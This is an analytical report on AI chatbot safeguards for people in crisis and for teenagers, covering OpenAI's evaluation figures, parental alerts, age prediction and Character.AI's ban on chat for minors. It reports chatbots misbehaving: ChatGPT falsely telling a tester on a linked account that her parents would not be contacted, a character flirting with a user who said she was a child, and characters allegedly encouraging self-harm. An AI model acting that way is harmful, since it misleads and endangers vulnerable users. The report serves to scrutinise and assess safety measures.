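To get this figure, OpenAI randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow the company to use their data. It removed the last reply from each, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and labelled the result automatically. Unlike the difficult tests, the sample contains sensitive conversations roughly as often as they occur in actual use. OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies and comparing the results with what users had received. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare kinds of content.

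The predicted improvement is less certain than it looks because OpenAI did not adjust for testing many categories at once. It called a change significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. At that threshold, with ten categories and no real changes, about one category would typically still show a significant change.

The absolute rate also seems high. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the share of replies that now seemed to break the policy for that area was two or three times as large. The policy may cover more than those signs, and a reply can be wrong because of something the user wrote much earlier. False alarms probably contribute as well. If the automatic labeller wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors would make up a third to a half of all flagged replies. OpenAI cautioned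 that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

The simulation also replaces only the final reply, so it tests how a new model continues a conversation that an older model began. It can't show where the conversation would have gone if the new model had written every reply.

### Why safeguards might weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, but it did not publish how the failure rate rises with conversation length. Without that data, several explanations remain possible, and they require different remedies.

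The simplest explanation for failures in long conversations is that each reply gives the model another chance to fail. At a constant failure rate of 1% per reply, about 10% of conversations with ten replies would contain a failure, compared with 63% of those with a hundred. Families and reporters who examine the longest chat logs are therefore likely to find failures even if the hundredth reply is as safe as the first.

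Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of single high-risk messages and 14% of simulated conversations, but this difference doesn't establish that its responses got worse as conversations went on. If each conversation had ten replies and Anthropic counted it as a failure when any one of them was inappropriate, a constant failure rate of 1.5% per reply would produce the 14%. Anthropic's conversations may have been shorter or harder than this example assumes, so a real decline is also possible. The figures can't be compared with OpenAI's dynamic scores either, because Anthropic counted scenarios and OpenAI counts replies.

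Other explanations do involve a change in the model's behaviour. One is that a model tends to continue in the tone a conversation already has. Training can help by rewarding the model for breaking with its own earlier tone.

Post-training may also rely too heavily on short conversations. If most of the examples are brief, the model learns how to respond to distress in the first few messages and has to extrapolate to the four-hundredth.

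The Astra card describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. A question that would be harmless from a student means something different from a person who wrote an hour earlier that they could not go on. The model has to connect the question to the earlier message, although thousands of words on other subjects may separate them. If the earlier message no longer fits within the amount of text the model can process at once, training cannot enable the model to take it into account.

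In its October 2025 post, OpenAI claimed that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. This could mean that 95% of conversations were free of failures, which would be a good result, or that 95% of individual replies were acceptable. In the second case, if failures were independent, only 36% of conversations with 20 replies would be free of failures. The claim also fits poorly with the scores OpenAI published two weeks later for the October model, which were 94.4% on mental health and 89.3% on expressed self-harm intent in typically very long conversations.

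### The May 2026 update

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced training and product changes for conversations in which danger becomes clear only gradually. It worked with mental health experts to revise its policies and train ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs when interpreting a request. If the request and those signs together suggest danger, the model should refuse to give harmful details, try to calm the situation and guide the user towards support.

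OpenAI reported the results as improvements in how often a model gave the intended safe response on difficult internal tests. It did not publish the rates before and after, or say whether a 50% improvement means a relative gain or a gain of 50 percentage points. Because no rate can exceed 100%, each reading implies a highest possible starting rate, shown in the last two columns.

| Test | Reported improvement | Highest starting rate if the gain is relative | Highest starting rate if the gain is in percentage points |
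|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Suicide and self-harm, across conversations | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Harm to others, across conversations | 52% | 66% | 48% |

The more natural reading is that the 50% is a relative gain, and OpenAI had reported most of its October results in relative terms. On that reading, before the update the model had failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm. This was more than a year and a half after the first family sued Character.AI and almost nine months after OpenAI's admission. The rate of intended responses after the update could be anything up to 100%, since a rise from 20% to 30% is a 50% improvement, and so is a rise from 60% to 90%.

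(There is a third possibility, that OpenAI meant a 50% fall in unsafe responses. The limits in the table would then not apply, but the wording of the post makes this less likely.)

A starting rate of no more than 67% is far below the 95% reliability that OpenAI had claimed in October, but this does not necessarily mean the models became worse. OpenAI designed the new tests around risk that emerges gradually, and it may have defined success more strictly, as giving the intended response rather than only avoiding a forbidden one. Still, the high reliability figure from one set of long conversations did not hold on another.

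The August document offers a partial check, because it has scores for GPT-5.5 Instant before and after its May update. The failure rate on the dynamic self-harm test fell only from 16.1% to 14.8%, and the large improvement came with the June update. OpenAI did not say which version of the model contained the training it announced on 14 May, so the small change in May does not refute the 50% figure. The training may have reached users later, or it may have helped with a kind of conversation that the dynamic test rarely produces.

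### Passing a warning from one chat to the next

The 39% improvement applies to cases where signs of risk are spread across separate conversations. For example, a person may describe a plan on Monday, then start a new chat on Tuesday with a question that looks innocent on its own. OpenAI introduced safety summaries for these cases. They are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later chat.

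A separate model, trained by OpenAI for safety reasoning, writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not as a general memory of a user's tastes and habits. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create the notes, how much earlier context to include and how long they should remain relevant. OpenAI also trained the chatbot to use them.

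OpenAI had the summaries rated more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI did not publish the distribution of the ratings or say who gave them. The accuracy average could mean that about two-thirds of the ratings were 4 and the rest were 5, or that about five in six were 5 and the rest were the lowest mark. The second case would be much more worrying, because a false note that someone had mentioned suicide could make ChatGPT treat ordinary questions as warning signs, and the user might never find out why.

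It did check for side effects. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't spoil normal use on average. But only a few users have a summary, and they have the most to lose if it is wrong, so an average over everyday chats is weak evidence of how the summaries affect them.

Like any detector of rare events, the system can miss the signs of a crisis, and if it misses them in the first conversation, it has no summary to pass on to the second. OpenAI also keeps the summaries only for a short time, which limits their use in a case like Adam Raine's, in which, by his parents' account, the danger built up over months. It did not say whether that means days or weeks.

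The notes also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They don't cover a user whose delusion grows a little in each new chat, or one who returns every evening because he no longer talks to anyone else. OpenAI still relies on the model to recognise these problems from the current conversation and whatever ChatGPT's ordinary memory supplies. The dynamic tests for delusions and emotional reliance, where the scores are highest, simulate extended conversations but not a series of separate ones.

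## Parental controls and age prediction in ChatGPT

Retraining and routing changed what ChatGPT writes to someone in crisis, but did not involve another person or help ChatGPT identify children. On 29 September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent. In January 2026, it added age prediction, which estimates which users are under 18 so that ChatGPT can apply stricter rules to them.

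OpenAI has published far less about how well these measures work than about its models. It does not appear to have released figures on how many families use the controls, how long alerts take to arrive, how many alerts are false or how often age prediction is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from outsiders who posed as teenagers.

### What a parent can set, and what stays private

The controls work only if both the parent and the teenager agree to them. Either can invite the other by email or phone, and their accounts are linked once the invitation is accepted. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a teenager can link with only one parent or guardian at a time, and either can end the link whenever they like. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent.

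While the accounts are linked, the parent can change these settings and the teenager cannot:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content (graphic material, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, extreme beauty ideals) | on |
| Saved memories | on |
| Voice mode | on |
| Image generation | on |
| Study Mode at the start of new chats | off |
| Quiet hours, during which the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | off |
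| Use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models | off |

The last default is in dispute. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, found in 2026 that OpenAI trains on teenagers' chats unless someone opts out. OpenAI's list describes linked accounts, so both claims may be right if the default is different for teenagers whose accounts aren't linked.

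Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations, either live or afterward. They receive information about the conversations only through safety alerts, which give the general reason for concern and link to support resources.

### From a message to an alert

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how self-harm alerts work. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and when it finds them, a small team of trained reviewers at OpenAI reads the material. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI also alerts the parent if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence, and in September 2026 it added alerts about eating disorders.

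Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) points out that the reporting duties of human therapists do not apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore chose to send the alerts and can change that policy, at least until California's Adam's Law takes effect in July 2027. The alerts go further than OpenAI's practice in August 2025, when it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. When it launched the controls, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

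Because signs of a crisis are rare, many of the detector's flags are likely to be false. A reviewer can discard obvious mistakes before they frighten a family, but review takes time and staff. About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users of all ages show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the rate were the same among teenagers, that would be 150,000 teenagers a week, or about 900 an hour.

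Reviewers only need to see accounts linked to a parent's. If one teenager in ten had a linked parent and each case took five minutes, OpenAI would need seven or eight reviewers on duty at all hours, not counting false flags. If every teenager had a linked parent, it would need 75. As more families signed up, a company with a fixed number of reviewers would have to raise the detector's threshold or send alerts later.

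OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes alert a parent when there was no real danger, and said it preferred this to staying silent. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how far the company acts on that preference without knowing the shares of false and missed alerts. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Torney and Radesky, August 2026) lists missed alerts, the delay before alerts arrive, and the number of linked families among the things OpenAI had not disclosed.

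The alerts can reach only parents who have linked their accounts with their teenager's. Spark and Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* cites a Family Online Safety Institute survey in which almost half of parents did not use the controls available on other digital media. If parents used ChatGPT's controls at the same rate, the alerts could reach only about half of them, even if the system detected every case. The share may well be lower, because the teenager must also agree to the controls.

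### What happened when testers tried the alerts

Early testers found the alerts slow. A father who tried the controls in October 2025 wrote in a column that LiFO published in Greek that an alert reached him 24 hours after a dangerous conversation. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that month that alerts about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours in its tests.

In November, the Family Online Safety Institute tested the controls with a simulated teenager's account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* lists delayed enforcement, weak age checks and exposure to risky content among the gaps. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes the institute as calling the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent". A test with one simulated account can show that a weakness exists, but gives little idea of how often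 real families would encounter it. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) also notes that the test predates OpenAI's current version of the controls.

The largest test, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), appeared on 7 October. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, about half of them before OpenAI introduced a new teen mode in August and the rest afterwards. They tested the alerts in two ways.

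In one experiment, testers created more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts on the free plan and linked each to a parent's account. Each tester played one of four teenagers, two in a crisis over suicide or self-harm and two with an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures, but none led to an alert.

The other evidence comes from two accounts used for weeks of general mental health testing. Both belonged to supposed 13-year-olds with linked parents. Before the August launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, and psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from the second account, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts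 again arrived, within an hour of testing on the relevant topics.

That hour matches OpenAI's target. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, said in August that it aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The alerts therefore seem to have become faster since 2025, although two alerts are very little evidence. Neither alert included the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened an hour or a day earlier.

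OpenAI disputed the findings. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and added this condition to a help page after seeing the draft report. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active (Los Angeles Times, *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). Common Sense Media checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and kept its conclusion.

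It did not report how many had been linked for longer, and the meaning of the result depends on that number. If ten accounts were past the three-hour mark, the lack of alerts is strong evidence that the system misses explicit disclosures. If only two were, the experiment mostly measured a start-up delay. That delay is also a weakness, since a worried parent may set up the controls on the evening they are needed, but it is much easier to fix.

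Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive topics and not on how serious a message is, but its data also fit other explanations. The new accounts were on the free plan, while the accounts that produced alerts were paid. The long-running accounts also had many more opportunities to trigger an alert. They produced four alerts from 792 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, or about one in 200, so a short conversation would usually produce none even if history played no part. A better experiment would add a single explicit disclosure to older accounts that had been used only for ordinary homework conversations.

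### Trusted Contact for adults

OpenAI's parental controls end when the teenager turns 18. On 7 May 2026, the company began to offer adults a similar alert, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept.

If OpenAI's software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then examine the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that says self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in with the user. OpenAI does not send any part of the chat.

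Warning the user is more respectful than reporting them secretly, but it also gives someone who does not want help a reason to stop typing. The user also has to sign up for the feature in advance. Engadget recounts the death of Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29 and died by suicide in early 2025. Her mother later found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, and said that the family, Sophie's best friend and her therapist had not known how serious things were. An alert might have told one of them, but people who hide their distress from everyone close to them may be the least likely to name a contact.

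Trusted Contact sends alerts only about suicide and self-harm, although several of the suits against OpenAI concern delusions. OpenAI has not published how many adults have named a contact or how many alerts it has sent.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

ChatGPT automatically gives extra protection to teenagers who state their real age when they sign up, and uses age prediction to try to identify those who don't. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a separate model uses the account's age, the times of day its owner is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of their conversations. No single sign proves a user's age, since a teacher and a pupil may both ask about algebra, but a model can combine many weak signs to estimate the probability that a user is under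 18.

OpenAI says ChatGPT defaults to the safer teen experience when the system is not confident about a user's age or has too little information. Taken literally, this would put nearly every new account into the teen experience, because a new account has almost no history. OpenAI presumably gives a stated adult age considerable weight and requires evidence to override it, but it has not published the threshold.

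An adult wrongly classed as under 18 can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. The user can also skip the check and keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after they verify it.

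OpenAI delayed the launch in the European Union "to account for regional requirements", which it did not specify. It said in January 2026 that the launch would follow within weeks. Its help page later included a rule that Persona may ask users in Italy for both a selfie and a document, which suggests that the system had reached at least that country.

Before the system existed, Vaishnavi J, who advises companies on youth safety, argued in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that age prediction would be ChatGPT's first safeguard, because it lacks the natural checks that other platforms can fall back on, such as app stores, payment cards or device controls. J asked how accurate the predictions would need to be when an error means treating a 13-year-old as an adult.

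### Error rates, and an example with 1,000 accounts

OpenAI's age prediction system at one point reportedly classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Engadget and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. This is the only public error rate. OpenAI told the Journal that the system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, which neither confirms nor denies the number. The reports do not say how OpenAI measured the rate or whether it still applies, so 12% is best treated as one plausible value, not the current rate.

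There is no figure for how often ChatGPT mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults whom ChatGPT had put in the teen experience, but complaints don't measure how common the problem is.

Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. The example below uses 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to minors. That is roughly the proportion on ChatGPT if 100 million of its roughly one billion weekly users are teenagers. The first column of results uses the reported 12% and assumes that the system wrongly classes 5% of adults as minors. The second assumes a more cautious threshold. All the rates except the 12% are invented.

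| | Less cautious threshold | More cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors classed as adults | 12 of 100 (12%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Adults classed as minors | 45 of 900 (5%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| Accounts in the teen experience | 133 | 231 |
| Share of those accounts that belong to adults | 34% | 58% |

The cautious threshold protects eight more minors and restricts 90 more adults, or about eleven adults for each additional minor protected. With a billion users, the less cautious system would miss 12 million minors and restrict 45 million adults. Whether the cautious threshold is justified depends on how much harm each mistake does. Adults restricted by mistake lose some kinds of role-play and graphic content, but can regain access with a selfie. The stricter teen rules don't cover a minor the system misses, though the self-harm safeguards that OpenAI applies to everyone still do.

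It is also unclear whether the reported 12% is a share of all minors or only of those who gave a false age. Suppose 70 out of 100 minors gave their real age. ChatGPT puts those 70 in the teen experience without prediction, so the system only has to find the other 30. If the 12% is a share of all 100, the system misses 12 of those 30, or 40%. If it is a share of the 30, the system misses three or four.

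Common Sense Media's test points towards the higher figure. Its testers registered several accounts with an age of 19, then used them for a week as young teenagers would. They sent about 1,000 prompts in over 160 chats, during and after school hours, on subjects such as homework and summer camp. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, even repeating the age correctly, but none of the accounts moved to the teen experience.

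If the system missed 12% of such accounts, and each miss was independent, the chance of missing all three would be about 0.2%. At a 40% miss rate, it would be 6%. The test may still be unfair to OpenAI, because the system also uses account age and habits over time, and a week provides little of either. But a user's own statement that she is 13 is stronger evidence than the hour she logs in. OpenAI could use it to switch on the safer default at once, though this would sometimes mistake a novelist, or a parent asking on a child's behalf, for a minor.

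An error in identifying a user's age can also remove protection that a family has already set up. When OpenAI identifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, it removes the parental controls, stops the alerts, and notifies both the parent and the teenager. OpenAI acknowledges that an account may leave the teen experience too soon. The teenager then has to verify their age and accept a new invitation before the parent is linked again.

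### What changes for a user classed as under 18

OpenAI added rules for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. According to Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, the model must put a teenager's safety ahead of their freedom to choose, take extra care when discussing body image and eating, and encourage support from family, friends or professionals. It must not play romantic, sexual or violent roles, even if they are mild or fictional. It should also avoid helping teenagers hide risky behaviour from their caregivers. This last rule addresses the secrecy that the Raines allege ChatGPT encouraged.

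On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined its protections for teenagers into a mode called ChatGPT for Teens, which turns on automatically when users say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also announced stricter rules on attachment, under which ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Other additions include study tools and reminders to take breaks.

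ChatGPT's under-18 mode uses the same model as the ordinary chatbot, with added instructions, classifiers and settings. A teenager's experience therefore depends on how well the current model follows the under-18 rules. OpenAI has begun testing this and publishes the results in its system cards. The areas tested include self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI trained the model on the under-18 rules and tested it in six categories. Such tests can show how a model treats a user it has been told is a teenager, but they don't test whether ChatGPT can identify which users are teenagers.

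Common Sense Media ran the same mental health prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch. The table shows what ChatGPT included in its replies to the 201 prompts that the psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource.

| Content of the reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
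| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as telling the user to act immediately | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 replies and is harder to dismiss as chance. It was steepest for depression, where the share of replies naming a hotline dropped from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, that share dropped from 88% to 77%, though the share offering some resource stayed at 88%. Before the launch, almost every reply to these prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, 13% did.

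A teenager using ChatGPT in September was less likely to get a hotline number than one using it in July, but the new mode may not be the cause. ChatGPT switched to GPT-5.6, which had scored lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's self-harm test, during the first round of tests. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it could not separate the effects of the new model from those of the new mode. Replies also became about half as long, which leaves less room for a hotline number or a question.

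These results are compatible with good scores from OpenAI. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and its clinicians judged much of the advice sound. A test that looks for forbidden content would pass such replies. Common Sense Media also required them to direct the teenager to help, and set a pass mark of 95%. Its reviewers also found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources when they weren't needed. None of the 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder warranted a crisis resource, but 27 replies included one. ChatGPT omitted help in more than a quarter of serious cases, so it has trouble distinguishing them from mild ones.

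The updated rules on attachment apparently had little effect on ChatGPT's behaviour. Testers sent 168 prompts about its feelings, friendship and similar subjects from accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. But it still told testers its favourite colour, and when one said that friends were worried about how much she talked to it, it replied that she did not have to stop. Most answers were nearly the same as before the launch. Testers also found no difference in how it treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

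Break reminders were also rare. Testers saw two in almost 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. On the day of the report, OpenAI said that fewer than 2% of teenage users had spent over three consecutive hours on ChatGPT, which could be close to two million out of 100 million teenagers.

Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. The institute behind the report has ties to both sides of the argument, since the OpenAI Foundation pays part of its costs and Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, which OpenAI endorsed. According to the report, ChatGPT failed to meet the law's requirements on referrals, alerts and age checks. The testers did not measure how closely the clinical reviewers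 agreed with one another. The hotline counts are more reliable than the overall rating because they depend less on the reviewers' judgement.

### Objections from teenagers, parents and adults

Alerting a parent protects a teenager only if the parent will help. In Common Sense Media's test, a tester posing as a teenage girl with an abusive father told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. OpenAI's help page describes no way to choose a different recipient, and a teenager can link with only one adult. OpenAI says it shares only what is needed for the teenager's safety. This protects the content of the conversation, but learning that the conversation took place may be enough to provoke a violent parent.

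Teenagers who know about the alerts may also stop confiding in ChatGPT, and some of them have nobody else to tell. OpenAI argues that failing to alert parents is worse. That is persuasive when a life is at risk, but less so when a teenager only wants to talk about feeling low. A high threshold for alerts would account for that difference. What ChatGPT tells teenagers about the threshold must also be accurate, because they may rely on it. But in at least one conversation, ChatGPT told a tester on a linked account that it would not contact her parents, although the alerts were switched on.

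The opposite complaint is that the controls leave too much to parents, who have to know that the feature exists, set it up and get their child's consent. OpenAI said in 2025 that parental controls would be the most effective way to give teenagers a suitable experience until age prediction was ready. Since then, content limits have applied even when no parent is involved, but alerts still have not. Common Sense Media suggests extending some form of alert to teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's, or requiring teenagers to link accounts before they can use ChatGPT. Requiring a link would shut out teenagers whose parents refuse or cannot be asked, or give them a reason to register as adults.

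Privacy objections come mainly from adults. Those wrongly classified as minors have to show their face or passport to a company they did not choose to correct the error. OpenAI answers that it never receives the images and that nobody has to verify their age to keep using ChatGPT. Having to choose between restrictions and an age check is still a burden, but a smaller one than losing access. The prediction also uses people's topics and habits, and they can opt out of it only by verifying their age. J accepts that safety and privacy can conflict but argues that companies often overstate the conflict and overlook designs that serve both.

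### What training cannot supply

The strongest case for measures outside the model is that training cannot give a model the user's age or enable it to act after the user closes the app. Even if a reply fails to persuade a teenager to talk to her mother, an alert still reaches the mother.

The test with accounts registered to 19-year-olds shows that these measures can fail even when ChatGPT recognises a child. ChatGPT identified the user as a 13-year-old and said so, but the account kept its adult settings. More training on how to recognise children would not have helped. The Raine and Habib families likewise say that ChatGPT already had their sons' ages but had no mechanism for using that information to call an adult.

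OpenAI has now built another safeguard for teenagers with a linked parent. For other teenagers, and for adults who have not named a contact, ChatGPT's reply is still the main safeguard, and the quality of that reply depends on the model's training.

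## Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for under-18s

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s chat with its characters, though adults still could. It had previously given teenagers a separate model, an approach similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT, trained it to treat them differently from adults and offered their parents alerts.

### The measures that kept teenagers chatting

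Character.AI changed its service for minors in October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia sued. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* describes the changes as an attempt to block sexual conversations. On 12 December, after two Texas families filed another suit, the company said it had spent the past month developing a separate language model for teenagers. The aim was to make them less likely to come across or prompt "sensitive or suggestive content", according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reported that the limits were "more conservative" than those for adults, especially on romance. The company also promised parental controls, a notice about time spent on the service, and clearer disclaimers on characters that play doctors or psychologists (RetailWire).

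Character.AI introduced reports for parents, called Parental Insights, in March 2025. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) explains that the teenager had to switch the reports on and could switch them off again. By October, the company was also restricting which characters minors could use and what kinds of conversation they could have, according to Metz in *Character.AI Chat Ban*.

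Most of the evidence on how well these measures worked comes from critics. In April 2025, four months after Character.AI announced the teen model, Common Sense Media published a risk assessment of the service. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites the assessment to support claims that characters took part in sexual role-play and trivialised self-harm.

Reporters at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. According to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025), it kept flirting with one of the reporters, an adult, after she said she was a child. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described a similar experience. If the reporter was using an adult account, she was probably talking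 to the ordinary model, so her test is weak evidence about the teen model. But it suggests that telling a character you were a minor did not switch on the protections for minors. Testers later found the same gap in ChatGPT.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and filed an unredacted complaint that October. It alleges that during 2025 some characters insulted users and encouraged self-harm and disordered eating, and that at least some of those users were children. But The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Nobody can calculate the teen model's failure rate from these examples without knowing which model wrote the replies and what share of all its replies were harmful.

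### Why role-play is harder to make safe

ChatGPT has one default personality, and OpenAI writes the rules for it. Character.AI had more than 10 million characters, all made by users, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). A creator can choose a character's name, voice, description and greeting, then publish the character for others to use. Characters stay in role, and users can choose facts that they should always remember, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site.

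On a service like this, the character's description is typically part of the model's input, so replies depend on what a stranger wrote as well as on the company's training. A company can test the model with a sample of characters, but even 10,000 would be only 0.1% of 10 million.

The model also has to be trained both to stay in character and to protect users, and these aims can conflict. A good role-play model can convincingly play a menacing villain or a jealous boyfriend, but a line like "Don't leave me" that works in a story may be harmful to a lonely 14-year-old. To protect her, the model has to detect that she is no longer playing and break character.

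It is difficult to tell whether a role-play user is in crisis because the user's own messages are part of the fiction too. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 messages on a role-play service mention wanting to die, but only ten express the user's own feelings. A classifier that judges 95% of both kinds correctly would flag nine or ten of the real cases and about 50 lines of fiction, so roughly five out of six warnings would interrupt a story. If half of the messages were real, as might happen on a general assistant, only 5% of the warnings would be mistaken. The same classifier can therefore be useful on one service and irritating on another.

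Long-running characters make the problem worse, because a model tends to continue in a conversation's existing tone. Training can counter that tendency in a general assistant, but users come to Character.AI partly for a consistent tone.

OpenAI counts it as a failure when ChatGPT encourages unhealthy emotional reliance. Character.AI, by contrast, advertised "AI that feels alive", as Australia's eSafety Commissioner notes. The company would have to decide how much closeness it wanted to offer before it could train a companion to avoid fostering dependence.

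A developer can still train a role-play model to drop any role when a user seems to be in danger, run a classifier outside the role-play, and reject harmful character descriptions. But for the same amount of work, the model will probably miss more crises, or interrupt more stories, than a general assistant would.

### The change in October and November 2025

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots* defines open-ended chat as back-and-forth conversation between a user and a chatbot. Minors could initially still chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company said it would lower in the weeks before the ban.

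Minors could no longer converse with the characters, but they could still make videos, stories and streams with them. They could also generate images, within safety limits, and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. In the Stories feature, a user sets up a scene between characters and the service generates the story.

To enforce the ban, the company had to find minors who had not given their real age. It built a model that estimates age from the characters a person chooses to talk to and other data from the site or third parties (techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*). *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* also lists the user's conversations and any connected social media accounts as inputs.

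PiunikaWeb (2025), citing a Character.AI employee on Reddit, reported that Character.AI would immediately move anyone its system judged to be under 18 to the restricted version. An adult moved by mistake could reverse this with a selfie checked by Persona, which OpenAI also uses. PiunikaWeb later reported that Persona would ask for an identity document only if the selfie check failed, and that Character.AI said it never saw the documents.

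A person's choice of characters is a plausible but weak clue to their age. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that, among character descriptions on the site that gave an age, 21% in a sample of popular characters and 28% in a general sample included someone aged 13 to 17. The paper presents this as a sign that the user base was young. But adults also write about school life, so an age model that relied heavily on character choice would mistake some of them for minors. An adult mistaken for a minor on Character.AI loses open-ended chat, the site's main feature, until they pass an age check, whereas on ChatGPT they can still chat with restrictions. This gives Character.AI a stronger reason to avoid such mistakes, which means letting more minors through.

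Character.AI also announced a safety lab, which MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025) describes as an independent non-profit.

### How many users the ban reached

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban, and fewer than 10% of them, or no more than two million, said they were minors. The share was similar among US accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises a court filing by state attorneys general, reports that people had created 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, 2.1 million of them with a stated age under 18.

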